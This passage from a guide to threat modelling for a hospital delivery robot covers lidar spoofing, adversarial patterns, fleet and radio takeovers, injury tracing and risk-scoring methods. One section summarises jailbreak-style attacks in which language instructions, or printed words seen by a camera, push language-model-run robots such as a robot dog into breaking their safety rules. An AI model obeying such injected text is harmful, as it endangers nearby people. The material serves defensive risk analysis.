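In a further test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source self-driving system, drove into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. The vehicle was going at only 5 km/h, to avoid damaging the test site. Nobody has shown such an attack making a self-driving car crash at 60 km/h, which leaves a gap in the evidence for carmakers. The slow test is more relevant to the hospital robot, which has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second (5.4 km/h). But the equipment is costly, and an attacker would have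 to set it up in a hospital corridor without being questioned.

Hiding an object from the lidar causes a crash only under certain conditions. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces attacks step by step from the sensor to the collision and notes what each step depends on. For this kind of attack, one condition is that the lidar outweighs the other sensors when the vehicle combines their readings. That condition belongs in the table as a vulnerability. The hospital robot meets it whenever its camera fails, because it then relies on the lidar.

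False lidar readings can also mislead a vehicle about where it is. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of at least 4.2 metres in all three lidar-based positioning methods it targeted. An error of that size could put the hospital robot in the wrong room on its map. This threat needs a separate row from the hidden pedestrian because the weakness is in how the robot matches lidar readings to a map.

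The last kind of weakness comes from instructions given in language. A language model receives its rules and the material it works on in the same form, so it cannot reliably tell them apart. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used language to make robots that run on language models, including the Go2, break their safety rules and behave harmfully.

Printed words can have a similar effect if a model sees them through a camera. iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a demonstration by VicOne, a car and robot security company. Its researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. When they put a flyer with combat-related words in front of the smiling woman, the dog took the fighting pose.

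VicOne trained the dog for the show, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often this would work on a commercial robot. It wouldn't work on the hospital robot's planner, which receives text from staff but no camera images. If the maker later connected the camera to the planner, the table would need a new row.

### Flaws in the ordinary software

An attacker may not need access to a model. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched an open database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed (79%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required physical access to the hardware.

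Only 255 of the records concern robots, so that headline figure mostly reflects the other records. The robot figures are still bad. An attacker on a network could exploit 167 of the 255 vulnerabilities without a login or any action by the user. The community found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software. This difference matters to a robot maker that plans to wait for its suppliers to repair their parts.

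By its own assessment, the community also found that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but nobody has demonstrated all of those attacks. According to its profile on CTFtime, a website for hacking competitions, researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise its events, so it has ties to a company with a commercial interest in robot security. The database also reflects where researchers have looked, so flaws that require taking a robot apart may be rare in it partly because fewer people have tried.

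Two cases in Modern Robotics & A.I. would give the hospital robot's team something specific to check. In one, anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, could open its control page without a password, watch through its cameras and steer it. In the other, Shark robot vacuums identified themselves to a cloud service with digital certificates. Someone who took a certificate from one vacuum could use it to send commands to others, because the service gave it far too many permissions. The hospital's team could also check whether someone who steals one robot's credentials could command the whole fleet.

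### Whether accidents belong in the same column

None of the STRIDE questions would directly reveal a hazard such as the shortage of wheelchair pictures. The team has to decide whether hazards belong in the threat column or in a separate safety analysis.

It makes sense to keep attacks and other causes together. Gong and colleagues use "risk" for both, and Nagaraja and colleagues include users who unintentionally give the robot a harmful instruction. The same weakness can also let either kind of cause lead to harm. In the lidar test, the software sometimes missed the pedestrian during an attack and sometimes without one, so a better detector would help with both.

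A shared table also reveals conflicts between safety and security. A safety engineer might want anyone in the corridor to be able to stop the hospital robot, but a security engineer might worry about strangers stopping it while it is carrying urgent samples. Intruders could send commands to the Vision 60, including the emergency stop. If the two engineers keep separate tables, each may choose a control that defeats the other's.

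The case for separation starts from the difference between safety and security. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) treats safety as concern for the damage a robot may do to its surroundings, and security as stopping the surroundings from disturbing the robot. It defines a vulnerability as a software or hardware mistake that a malicious person can use directly to gain access. The missing wheelchair pictures don't fit that definition. Neither does a detector that a printed pattern can fool, because the person using the pattern gains no access.

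Separation also has practical advantages. Tests can show how often a detector misses a wheelchair, but not how often someone will try to attack the detector. Ward staff should know about the robot's blind spots, whereas the maker may want to share the details of an unfixed security flaw with only a few people.

On balance, one table is better, provided that accidental and deliberate causes have separate rows and an extra column labels each cause as accidental or deliberate. The maker can then hide the sensitive rows from most readers. Combining attacks and accidents in a single row for "detector misses a person" would be a mistake, because their likelihoods can be very different.

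### Three rows for the hospital robot

These three rows are examples, and all three causes are deliberate. The numbers refer to the robot's inventory. The team can't assign the scores until it has worked out the consequences.

| Name | Asset | Threat | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model update | Person detector (5) | An intruder on the fleet server swaps the detector for an altered version that misses people | The robot installs whatever the server sends, without checking who made it |
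| Visual pattern that hides a person | Person detector (5) | Someone brings a printed pattern into the corridor that stops the detector from recognising the person wearing it or standing behind it | Unfamiliar patterns can make the detector miss a person, and the robot slows down early only for people whom the detector reports |
| Radio takeover | Maintenance radio (12) | Someone within radio range sends driving commands to the robot | The radio accepts commands from any nearby device, without checking who is sending them |

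The team could have found the tampered update through either method, since the UN annex covers update procedures and tampering is one of STRIDE's categories. The visual pattern is easier to find in a catalogue of attacks on AI. With STRIDE, they would find it only if their diagram included an arrow from the corridor to the camera.

The person with the pattern may not want to hurt anyone. They might have bought a patterned shirt to confuse surveillance cameras, without knowing that the robot also relies on a camera. The row still belongs with the attacks because they are deliberately trying to defeat person detectors. A patient's blanket that happens to have the same effect belongs in a separate row for accidents.

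The radio takeover shows that the inventory, which stopped at number 11, missed an asset. Technicians use a short-range radio to move the robot around the workshop, and nobody had listed it because it plays no part in deliveries. The team might have noticed it after reading about real cases, such as the flaw in Unitree's G1 humanoid that lets an attacker begin a takeover over Bluetooth (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, The Hacker News, 2026). The radio becomes asset 12. The hardware team owns it, hospital technicians can change its settings, and it feeds the route and motor software. If it fails, the technicians can plug in a cable.

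## Tracing consequences to physical harm

For the altered person detector, the consequence entry "the model misclassifies people" doesn't show whether anyone could be hurt, because it describes only a wrong output. The same entry would cover a patient missed behind a glass door, whom the robot drives past harmlessly, and a patient missed in the middle of the corridor, whom the robot may knock over.

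*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned behaviour, explains that engineers can't judge the harm from the model alone, because the same perception model can be harmless in software that controls nothing and dangerous once its output reaches a motor. The team therefore has to trace the error through the rest of the robot to its physical effects in the corridor.

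### From wrong output to injury

This illustrative table follows the altered detector through five steps.

| Step | What happens | What could stop the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The detector reports an empty corridor while a patient is standing in it | A check that compares the detector's results with the lidar's |
| Wrong plan | The route software keeps a path through the patient at full speed | Route software that slows down early for any obstacle, person or not |
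| Wrong motion | The motors drive the robot towards the patient at 1.5 m/s | An emergency brake that works without the detector |
| Contact | The robot hits the patient's legs | The patient steps aside, or a nurse presses the stop button |
| Injury | The patient falls and breaks a hip | A soft front on the robot, or a handrail within reach |

The team should check that each entry in the last column would work for this cause. The inventory's fallback for losing the detector is to slow to 0.3 m/s and rely on lidar. It wouldn't help here, because the altered detector is still running and sending results, so nothing would trigger the slowdown.

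Some attacks skip the first steps. Feng and colleagues describe one in which an unauthorised program joins the robot's internal messaging system and sends a false speed command that makes the motors exceed their safe limit. The radio takeover of the hospital robot similarly bypasses the detector and the planner, so a check on either would not stop it.

### How a fault spreads inside the robot

*SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) models how problems spread between parts of a humanoid robot. It divides the robot into seven layers: the physical body, sensing and perception, data processing, middleware (software that passes messages between programs), decision-making, applications, and the social interface through which people and the robot interact.

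For each pair of layers, they combine three numbers between 0 and 1. S is how easily the design would let a problem spread, E is how much evidence there is of such problems spreading in practice, and M is how well existing protections block them:

strength of one step = (0.6 × S + 0.4 × E) × (1 − M)

A cascade has two steps, and its strength is the product of their strengths. The study keeps a cascade only if each step has a strength of at least 0.3 and the product is at least 0.1.

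In an invented example for the hospital robot, the step from sensing to data processing has an S of 0.8, an E of 0.5 and an M of 0.5, which gives it a strength of 0.34. The step from data processing to decision-making has an S and E of 0.7 and nothing blocking it, so its strength is 0.7. The product is about 0.24, so the cascade stays on the list. Raising the first M from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower that step's strength to 0.27 and remove the whole cascade from the list. A team that uses cut-offs like these should also look at the paths just below them.

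Surve and colleagues first scored the defences of three robots and tested the scores by simulation. They then combined the strength of each defence with the cascade model to see which cascades left each robot most exposed. Three cascades repeatedly ranked among the most serious:

- physical body to sensing to data processing
- sensing to data processing to decision-making
- data processing to decision-making to applications

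Adding a third step didn't change which paths were the most dangerous.

None of these cascades ends with the robot moving, and the seven layers don't include the person it might hit. The model can help a team find the ways a wrong plan could arise, but the team itself has to add the motion, contact and injury that could follow.

### Whether the robot can stop in time

Suppose the hospital robot's route software ignores lidar obstacles more than 1.2 metres away, so that the robot doesn't brake for every trolley along the wall. The altered detector has missed a patient, so the robot reacts only when the lidar shows the patient at 1.2 metres. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.0 m/s². These figures are illustrative.

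The stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate. The first term, vt, is how far the robot travels at speed v before the brakes take hold. The second is the braking distance. The robot takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/a, or v²/2a.

At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.75 metres while reacting and 1.125 metres while braking, a total of 1.875 metres. The patient is 1.2 metres away, so the robot hits them.

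The same figures give the speed at impact. After reacting, the robot has 0.45 metres left to brake, so it hits at the square root of v² − 2a × 0.45, which is about 1.16 m/s. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², is about 112 joules at full speed and 68 joules at impact. Braking has removed 40% of the energy, but the robot is still moving at more than three-quarters of its original speed.

This calculation assumes the patient is standing still. If the patient is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the gap closes at 2.5 m/s and they collide after 0.48 seconds, just before the brakes take hold. The robot is still travelling at its full 1.5 m/s on impact.

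The result also depends on measuring t and a properly. The reaction time, t, includes capturing the sensor data, processing it and engaging the brakes. The team should measure the braking rate, a, with a full load on the hospital's own floors. If a wet floor halved the braking rate, the stopping distance would be 3 metres. Speed matters even more because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a lower speed limit is a very effective control.

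### What the collision does to a person

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, provide some of the evidence needed for the last step. They drove a wheeled mobility device, both unoccupied (60 kg) and carrying a dummy passenger (133 kg), into crash-test dummies. When it hit the adult dummy's lower legs, the estimated chance of a broken shinbone was 7.7% at 1.0 m/s, 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 33.2% at 3.1 m/s. The hospital robot's 1.16 m/s falls between the first two speeds. The risk would be 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70.

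Paez-Granados and Billard suggest keeping impact speed below 1.5 m/s to bring injury risks under 5%. That fits their results for serious injuries to a child's head and chest, but not for shin fractures, so a robot maker that relied on the 5% figure would underestimate the harm to adults.

A fall can injure a person more seriously than the collision that caused it. One of the adult dummy's three falls and seven of the child dummy's 14 would probably have caused a serious head injury. Such injuries could happen at any collision speed. But a dummy can't recover its balance, so the tests don't show how often a real person would fall. A frail patient is more likely to fall than a healthy visitor, and the broken hip in the example row would probably come from hitting the floor.

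Robot arms that work beside people have much stricter limits. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses energy thresholds of 0.49 joules for contact with a hand and 1.6 joules for the chest. The hospital robot's 68 joules would be more than 40 times the chest threshold.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains how engineers can derive such limits from pain thresholds. They treat the body part as a spring with stiffness k. If the body part can take a force F before it hurts, it can absorb F²/(2k) of energy. From that energy and the effective masses of the robot and the body part, they calculate the highest acceptable speed. Contact above that speed could hurt but would not necessarily break a bone, so the crash tests are a better guide to how serious the injury might be.

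### Rating the harm

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, calls a consequence a damage scenario. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* that a damage scenario must affect a road user. In their example from the standard, a false signal turns off a car's headlamp at night and the car hits a tree. The damage scenario includes the collision as well as the failed headlamp.

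Analysts rate each damage scenario in four categories. For the hospital robot, these might cover:

- Safety: a patient breaks a hip.
- Financial: the patient loses earnings while recovering.
- Operational: deliveries stop while engineers check the robots.
- Privacy: camera footage of patients leaks.

Each category gets its own rating of severe, major, moderate or negligible. The safety rating comes from ISO 26262, which also defines the severity classes in HARA. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lets analysts add categories if they justify them. Late blood samples don't need a new category, because any harm the delay causes a patient belongs under safety.

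The standard deliberately sets no weights for the four categories, as *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline* (2024) points out, so anyone who adds the ratings together is choosing weights. A simple sum, for example, treats a leaked video as equal to a broken hip. *ACTISM* (2024), a method for modelling threats to vehicles, states its weights explicitly and counts safety ten times as much as each of the other three categories.

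Even a stated rule can give odd results. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) scores each category 0, 1, 10 or 100, multiplies the scores by their weights, adds them up and divides by the highest possible total. A result of 0.45 or more is severe, and one from 0.05 to below 0.45 is major.

Suppose a collision scores 100 for safety and 0 in the other three categories. With safety weighted at 10 and the others at 1, the result is 1,000/1,300, or 0.77, which is rated severe. In their truck example, Lautenbach and colleagues add a fifth category for the fleet owner's losses and give it a weight of 10. If the collision costs the owner nothing, the result falls to 1,000/2,300, or 0.43, which is rated only major, even though the victim's injuries are the same.

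Simon, Hammi and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems*, avoid this by using the highest category risk as the overall risk. They compare an attack that makes a car brake or accelerate with one that spies on its occupants. The first has a severe safety impact and the second a severe privacy impact, but they judge both attacks difficult to carry out and so rate both as medium risks. Under this rule, low scores in other categories can't offset a serious harm, but the overall rating no longer shows which attack could kill someone.

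The hospital robot's team should keep the four ratings separate in its table. If managers want a single figure, the rule that produced it should appear next to it.

### Starting from the people

A team can also work in the other direction, from the person back to the robot. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, propose a method that begins with everything worth protecting and ends with training data for the robot's models. It has five steps:

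1. List the assets, including people, property and the environment, without leaving any out as unimportant.
2. List how each asset is exposed to harm, such as an arm near a moving part.
3. Turn each exposure into a scenario with a cause and an effect.
4. Simulate many versions of the scenario and label the dangerous ones.
5. Train the robot's models on the results.

One example is a humanoid robot that puts objects on tables in a kindergarten. The assets include the children, and one exposure is to falling objects. In the scenario, the robot puts a can 2 cm from the edge of a table, a child runs into the table and the can falls. The kindergarten requires objects to be at least 10 cm from the edge. Engineers would simulate the classroom with different tables, cans and lighting, and label each placement as safe or as a violation. They would then train models to find table edges reliably and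 to override the robot's planner when a placement violates the requirement.

The paper reports no test results, so it is unclear whether the method makes a robot safer. The labels in the example also depend only on the distance from the edge, not on whether the can would fall or hurt a child. Models trained on them would learn the kindergarten's rule and protect the children only as well as that rule does. For example, a tall, unstable object 11 cm from the edge would count as safe.

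The first three steps are useful even to a team that never trains a model this way. For the hospital robot, starting from patients would probably lead someone to ask how a person in a wheelchair is exposed, and then to notice how few training pictures include wheelchairs. If the team did simulate the corridor, it could label scenes by whether the robot detects the person in time to stop. At full speed, the robot would have to detect the person from at least 1.875 metres away.

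### Common mistakes in the consequence column

The most common mistake is probably to stop at the failure of a component or task. Grimmeisen, Sautter and Morozov (2024), in *Concept*, propose a way to calculate risk for a robot arm that picks up a test tube, carries it and puts it down. Their model ends either in success or in the failure of one of these skills. It would treat dropping an empty tube the same as dropping one full of a dangerous chemical. Engineers could still use the calculation to predict how often the arm will fail, but to trace the physical harm, someone has to add what was in the tube and who was standing nearby.

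Another mistake is to record only the worst case. Almost any collision could kill a sufficiently frail person, and a column with "death" in every row doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first. Severity also depends on the circumstances. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates the safety impact of a headlamp fault as major when the car is driving at night and moderate in a less dangerous situation. It is better to record both the likely harm and the worst credible harm, as in this illustrative table for the three attacks on the hospital robot.

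| Name | Likely harm | Worst credible harm | Other impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model update | The robot brakes late and bruises a patient's legs | A frail patient falls and suffers a fatal head injury, and the same could happen on any ward that uses the robots | The hospital withdraws the whole fleet |
| Visual pattern that hides a person | The robot brakes late and bruises the person whom the pattern hides | That person falls and breaks a hip | One robot is out of service for checks |
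| Radio takeover | The robot hits a wall or blocks a corridor | The attacker drives the robot into a patient at 1.5 m/s without braking | Samples are lost or late |

Teams also forget that the robot's safe stop can cause harm. When the onboard computer freezes, the hospital robot's brakes engage. If that happens in a doorway, staff have to move a 100 kg machine with locked wheels before they can get a patient's bed through. A sudden stop can also trip someone walking close behind.

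An attacker may even want the robot to stop. In another chain that Feng and colleagues describe, a laser pulse creates a false obstacle and the robot brakes hard to avoid it. Odinokov and Yavorskiy add that warehouse robots can block one another even when each behaves correctly, and several delivery robots could do the same in a hospital corridor. The table therefore needs a separate row for the robot stopping, with an entry for the people it might hold up.

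## Scoring and ranking the risks

The hospital robot's three rows now have threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, but the maker still has to decide which to deal with first. The best-known way to rank them is the expected-loss formula that follows from RAND's definitions:

R = T × V × C

For the robot, T is the number of attempts the team expects in a year, V is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and C is the average loss from a success. If the team measures loss in injury days (days on which someone can't live as they normally would), multiplying T, V and C gives injury days per year. This figure covers only safety, so the team keeps the financial, operational and privacy ratings separate.

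C has to be an average over all the possible outcomes of a successful attack, weighted by their probability. Suppose a successful tampered update always leaves someone with bruised legs for 10 days and also has a 0.4% chance of killing a patient, which the team counts as 10,000 days of injury. C is then 10 + 0.004 × 10,000, or 50. Four-fifths of that figure comes from a death that the team will probably never see, and depends on the team's judgement of how many days of injury a death equals.

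All the scores below are illustrative.

| Name | T (attempts a year) | V (chance of success) | C (injury days per success) | R (injury days a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model update | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50 | 3.0 |
| Visual pattern that hides a person | 2 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Radio takeover | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 7.5 |

The radio takeover ranks first and the pattern last. But every input is a guess, and the pattern's V is an especially poor one, because it depends on the lighting, the distance, the exact detector and whether the lidar stops the robot anyway. A team that has tested nothing might only be able to place V between 0.01 and 0.4. The pattern's risk then runs from 0.4 to 16, so the team can't rank the three risks, because the pattern's could be the smallest or more than twice as large as the radio takeover's.

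The team can still use the formula by working backwards to find the values of V that would change the ranking. The pattern's risk is 40 × V, so it ranks above the tampered update when V exceeds 0.075 and above the radio takeover when V exceeds about 0.19. A rough estimate of V is enough, so the team needs only to print a few patterns, put them on a dummy and check whether the robot hits it more or less often than one time in five.

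### Where the formula works and where it fails

The National Academies trace the formula back to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames, and it still suits floods well. River records give the threat, engineering models give the chance that a levee fails, and property data give the damage. Even for floods, an uncertainty of a factor of three to ten is not unusual.

Accidents with the hospital robot are more like floods than terrorist attacks. The maker can count how many wheelchair users the robot meets in a month and measure how often the detector misses them, and recording these numbers in a table doesn't change them.

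The committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound way to break down terrorism risk, but judged that multiplying them is "not an adequate calculation tool". It quoted Rasmussen's 1976 warning that a well-known study of reactor accidents had assumed failures are basically random, which is not true of deliberate acts.

The mathematician Louis Anthony Cox had made a fuller case against the formula two years before the committee reported. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), he argued that it can misdirect money meant to reduce risk. He developed the argument with Gerald Brown of the Naval Postgraduate School.

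### Attackers respond to defences

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. He chooses the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because he read it. If he had instead chosen whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would have proved correct.

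Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can strike one of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and 60% at port B, and a successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one port, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts the deaths at either port to 200,000.

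The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out in advance, which the formula does not include. A conventional analysis spends the whole budget on Port B because it looks like the obvious target. That is the right choice if the attacker can't learn much in advance. If he can find out whether an attack on B would work, splitting the budget saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending only B, because there is a 40% chance that the attack wouldn't work and he would turn to A.

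The same thing could happen to the robot on a smaller scale. If the maker secured the radio and half of the people who would have attacked it turned to the fleet server instead, T for the tampered update would rise from 0.2 to 0.45 and its risk from 3.0 to 6.75, even though the server had not changed.

V also depends on the attacker's patience. Brown and Cox point out that attackers succeed more often if they wait for a good moment. Someone who wants to take over the robot by radio can wait for a night when few staff are about, so a V measured on an ordinary afternoon would be too low.

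### Factors that rise together

Multiplying average values is safe only if the factors are independent. Suppose the team doesn't know whether anyone has published instructions for a certain attack, and thinks both cases are equally likely.

| Case | T | V | Successes a year (T × V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published instructions | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Published instructions | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

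Multiplying the average T by the average V gives 0.5 successes a year. The true average is 0.82, so the formula understates the risk by nearly 40%, because the same instructions that lead more people to try also help more of them succeed. Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. If a hospital guards most closely what people attack most often, a high T goes with a low V.

*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) notes that correlations like these can reverse a ranking. The team can handle them fairly easily by scoring each case separately and then averaging the results, as in the table. The National Academies agree that analysts can in principle estimate probabilities that allow for correlation and still multiply them, but they see no such simple fix for attackers who react to the defences.

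### Multiplying categories

Many teams don't have even rough frequencies, so they rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. Multiplying them is a mistake because the ratings only give an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

If likelihood and severity are multiplied, a risk with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5 scores 10, and one with a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 3 scores 12, so the second ranks higher. If the top severity category were labelled 7 instead of 5, which is just as legitimate, the scores would be 14 and 12. The order would reverse, although neither risk had changed.

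A National Academies committee examined a more elaborate version called TRAM, which the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey used. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how much various features of a target would matter to terrorists, then multiplied the weighted sum of these ratings by a similar score for deterrence. The committee doubted that anyone could estimate so many factors reliably, and objected to reporting results to three or four significant figures.

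In an example with invented data, another method gave part of Chicago an index of 52.48 before security improvements and 68.78 afterwards, which its developers called a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee pointed out that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, their order could be reversed.

A risk matrix avoids the multiplication by plotting likelihood against severity on a grid and colouring the cells, but it has a different fault, because very different risks can fall in the same cell. In an illustrative matrix for the robot, "rare" means fewer than 0.1 successes a year and "occasional" means 0.1 to 1. "Minor" means fewer than 25 injury days and "serious" means 25 to 100. Occasional, serious risks are red, and rare, serious ones are amber.

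A risk with 0.1 successes a year and 25 injury days per success has an expected harm of 2.5 injury days a year and is rated red. A risk with 0.09 successes a year and 90 injury days per success has an expected harm of 8.1 injury days a year but is rated amber. A manager who dealt with the red risk first would put off the one with about three times the expected harm.

The matrix works a little better for the three attacks on the robot. The radio takeover is red, the tampered update is amber, and the pattern is rated occasional but minor, which most people would also colour amber. If the team can't tell two risks apart, a tie is more accurate than scores of 3.0 and 2.0. The matrix is tolerable for a first sorting, as long as each rating has a written definition and someone looks closely at the risks near the boundaries.

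### What the formula's defenders reply

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in a 2010 paper, calling expected loss a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argue that every probability, whether of a flood or a terrorist attack, depends on what the person estimating it knows. In a later reply, Ezell added that intelligence analysts do take the attackers' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't prove the critics' own methods would work on real problems.

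Brown and Cox answer that analysts can't account for information that an attacker has and they lack. They also say that one counterexample, however small, disproves a general claim. They are right about that, but it doesn't answer the complaint about their alternatives. A counterexample with two ports shows that the formula can fail, but it doesn't show that a team with a few dozen rows and a few weeks could do better with another method.

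According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox would replace it with a two-level model. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least damage. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the ports example, that favours splitting the budget, because no single attack can then kill more than 200,000 people.

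Others have tried to fix the formula. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) assesses consequence, vulnerability and threat separately, but lets the likelihood of each attack change as attackers respond to security spending. Despite their criticism, the National Academies still recommended building on threat, vulnerability and consequence.

Even TRAM helped the Port Authority choose protection for one of its assets. A simulated bomb blast showed that the damage could be worse than the authority's engineers had expected. The analysts then compared several combinations of protective measures, and the authority chose one it could afford. The benefit probably came mostly from the simulation and from comparing the options systematically, not from multiplying ratings.

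The objections apply only partly to the hospital robot. Neither the person in a patterned shirt nor the missing wheelchair pictures involves an attacker studying the maker's defences. The maker also isn't dividing a fixed budget between two ports, since it may be able to fix several weaknesses cheaply. The formula is a reasonable tool for accidents. For deliberate attacks, it helps identify which estimate matters most, but no decision should rest on a small difference between two scores.

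### Rating how feasible an attack is

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the road-vehicle standard that the impact ratings come from, analysts rate how feasible each attack is, from very low to high, instead of estimating how often attacks will happen. They combine this with the impact rating to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

One way to rate feasibility is to add up points for what the attacker needs. The standard's example scheme scores five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies the scheme to the robot. Its points are illustrative, and its last column uses a typical matrix.

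| Name | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Feasibility | Impact | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model update | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Medium (17) | Severe | 4 |
| Visual pattern that hides a person | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | Medium (18) | Major | 3 |
| Radio takeover | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | High (9) | Severe | 5 |

The order is the same as with the formula, and the team didn't have to invent a number of attempts per year. But the scheme has built-in weights. Work that takes up to a month scores 4 points and work that takes up to six months scores 17, so the time estimate can easily outweigh everything else. And because the ratings leave out T, an attack that nobody has reason to carry out gets the same feasibility rating as an equally easy one that many people would want to try.

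Feasibility can also change quickly. The pattern scores 18 because someone has to design it for this particular detector, whose details the maker keeps confidential. If that person posts the design online, anyone with a printer can use it, so the score drops to about 1, feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises to 4.

AI is likely to make such changes more common. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, describes building tools that guide and even automate attacks on robots, and says they can learn to exploit a new target within seconds. His company, Alias Robotics, partly funded the work, so he has an interest in making the subject seem urgent. Still, points for time and expertise are based on a human attacker, and a team that gave an attack 6 points for expertise last year should check whether the attack still needs an expert.

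Another option is to score individual software flaws, most often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily someone could exploit it and how it would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw that stops a robot's screen can get the same basic score as one that stops its brakes, because both count as a loss of availability. The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which Mayoral-Vilches and others proposed in 2018, adds physical safety and the time since the flaw became public to the score.

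Such scores help a maker decide which patch to install first. They don't measure the risk to a patient, because they describe a flaw without accounting for the corridor where the robot works. They are also of little use for the pattern, since no single line of code is at fault.

### Simulating the ranges

The team can have a computer draw values for V from a range instead of choosing one, recalculate the risks thousands of times and count how often each risk comes first. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) recommends this in place of coloured matrices, which he says give arbitrary and inconsistent results. He wants companies to express AI threats as ranges of frequency and financial loss so that they can work out how much money to hold in reserve.

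It is hard to find a source for the ranges. Huwyler classified 133 incidents reported to the AI Incident Database between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chains for seven. Such counts leave out failed attempts and unreported incidents, so a robot maker can't derive a value for T from them.

Surve and colleagues' *SoK* scored the humanoid robots Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit on how mature their security was. It set 39 known attacks against 35 defences and weighted the combinations by risk to give each robot a percentage. The paper used simulation to check the scores, which ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

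A simulation that varies the inputs only slightly is a good test of whether small errors would change the result, but a much weaker test for large errors, and the range for the pattern's V covers a factor of 40. If the simulation varies each input independently, errors in a table with more than a thousand cells tend to cancel out, whereas a mistake that affects many cells at once would not. The attacks and defences came from 89 published studies, and Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyber attack on a humanoid, so there was no record of real attacks to check the scores against.

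A simulation's results also depend on how likely each value in a range is assumed to be, which is easy to overlook. In the hospital robot example, suppose every figure is fixed except the pattern's V, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.4. If all values in that range are equally likely, the pattern is the largest of the three risks in about 54% of runs. If each doubling of V is equally likely, so that 0.01 to 0.02 gets as many draws as 0.1 to 0.2, the pattern is the largest in 21%. Both are common ways to represent uncertainty about V, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the pattern is probably the largest risk.

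The team should fix the radio first, because it ranks above the tampered update under every method here. It should also test the pattern before debating its rank. The test would take an afternoon with a dummy and a printer, and would improve the ranking more than another thousand runs.

### The EU's assessment of connected and automated vehicles

An EU assessment from January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), used expert ratings on a much larger scale. It covers cars, vans, trucks and buses that have network connections or automated driving. The group consists of the member states, the Commission and ENISA. The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) offers the assessment for download alongside its guidance on suppliers.

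In the first of three phases, experts from the member states identified 107 risks, concentrating on deliberate acts. Nearly all the risks fell into six groups of assets and a seventh group for suppliers that a hostile government might pressure. In the second phase, the same experts gave each risk an impact and a likelihood category, with reasons. In the third, workshops and further discussions led to the conclusions.

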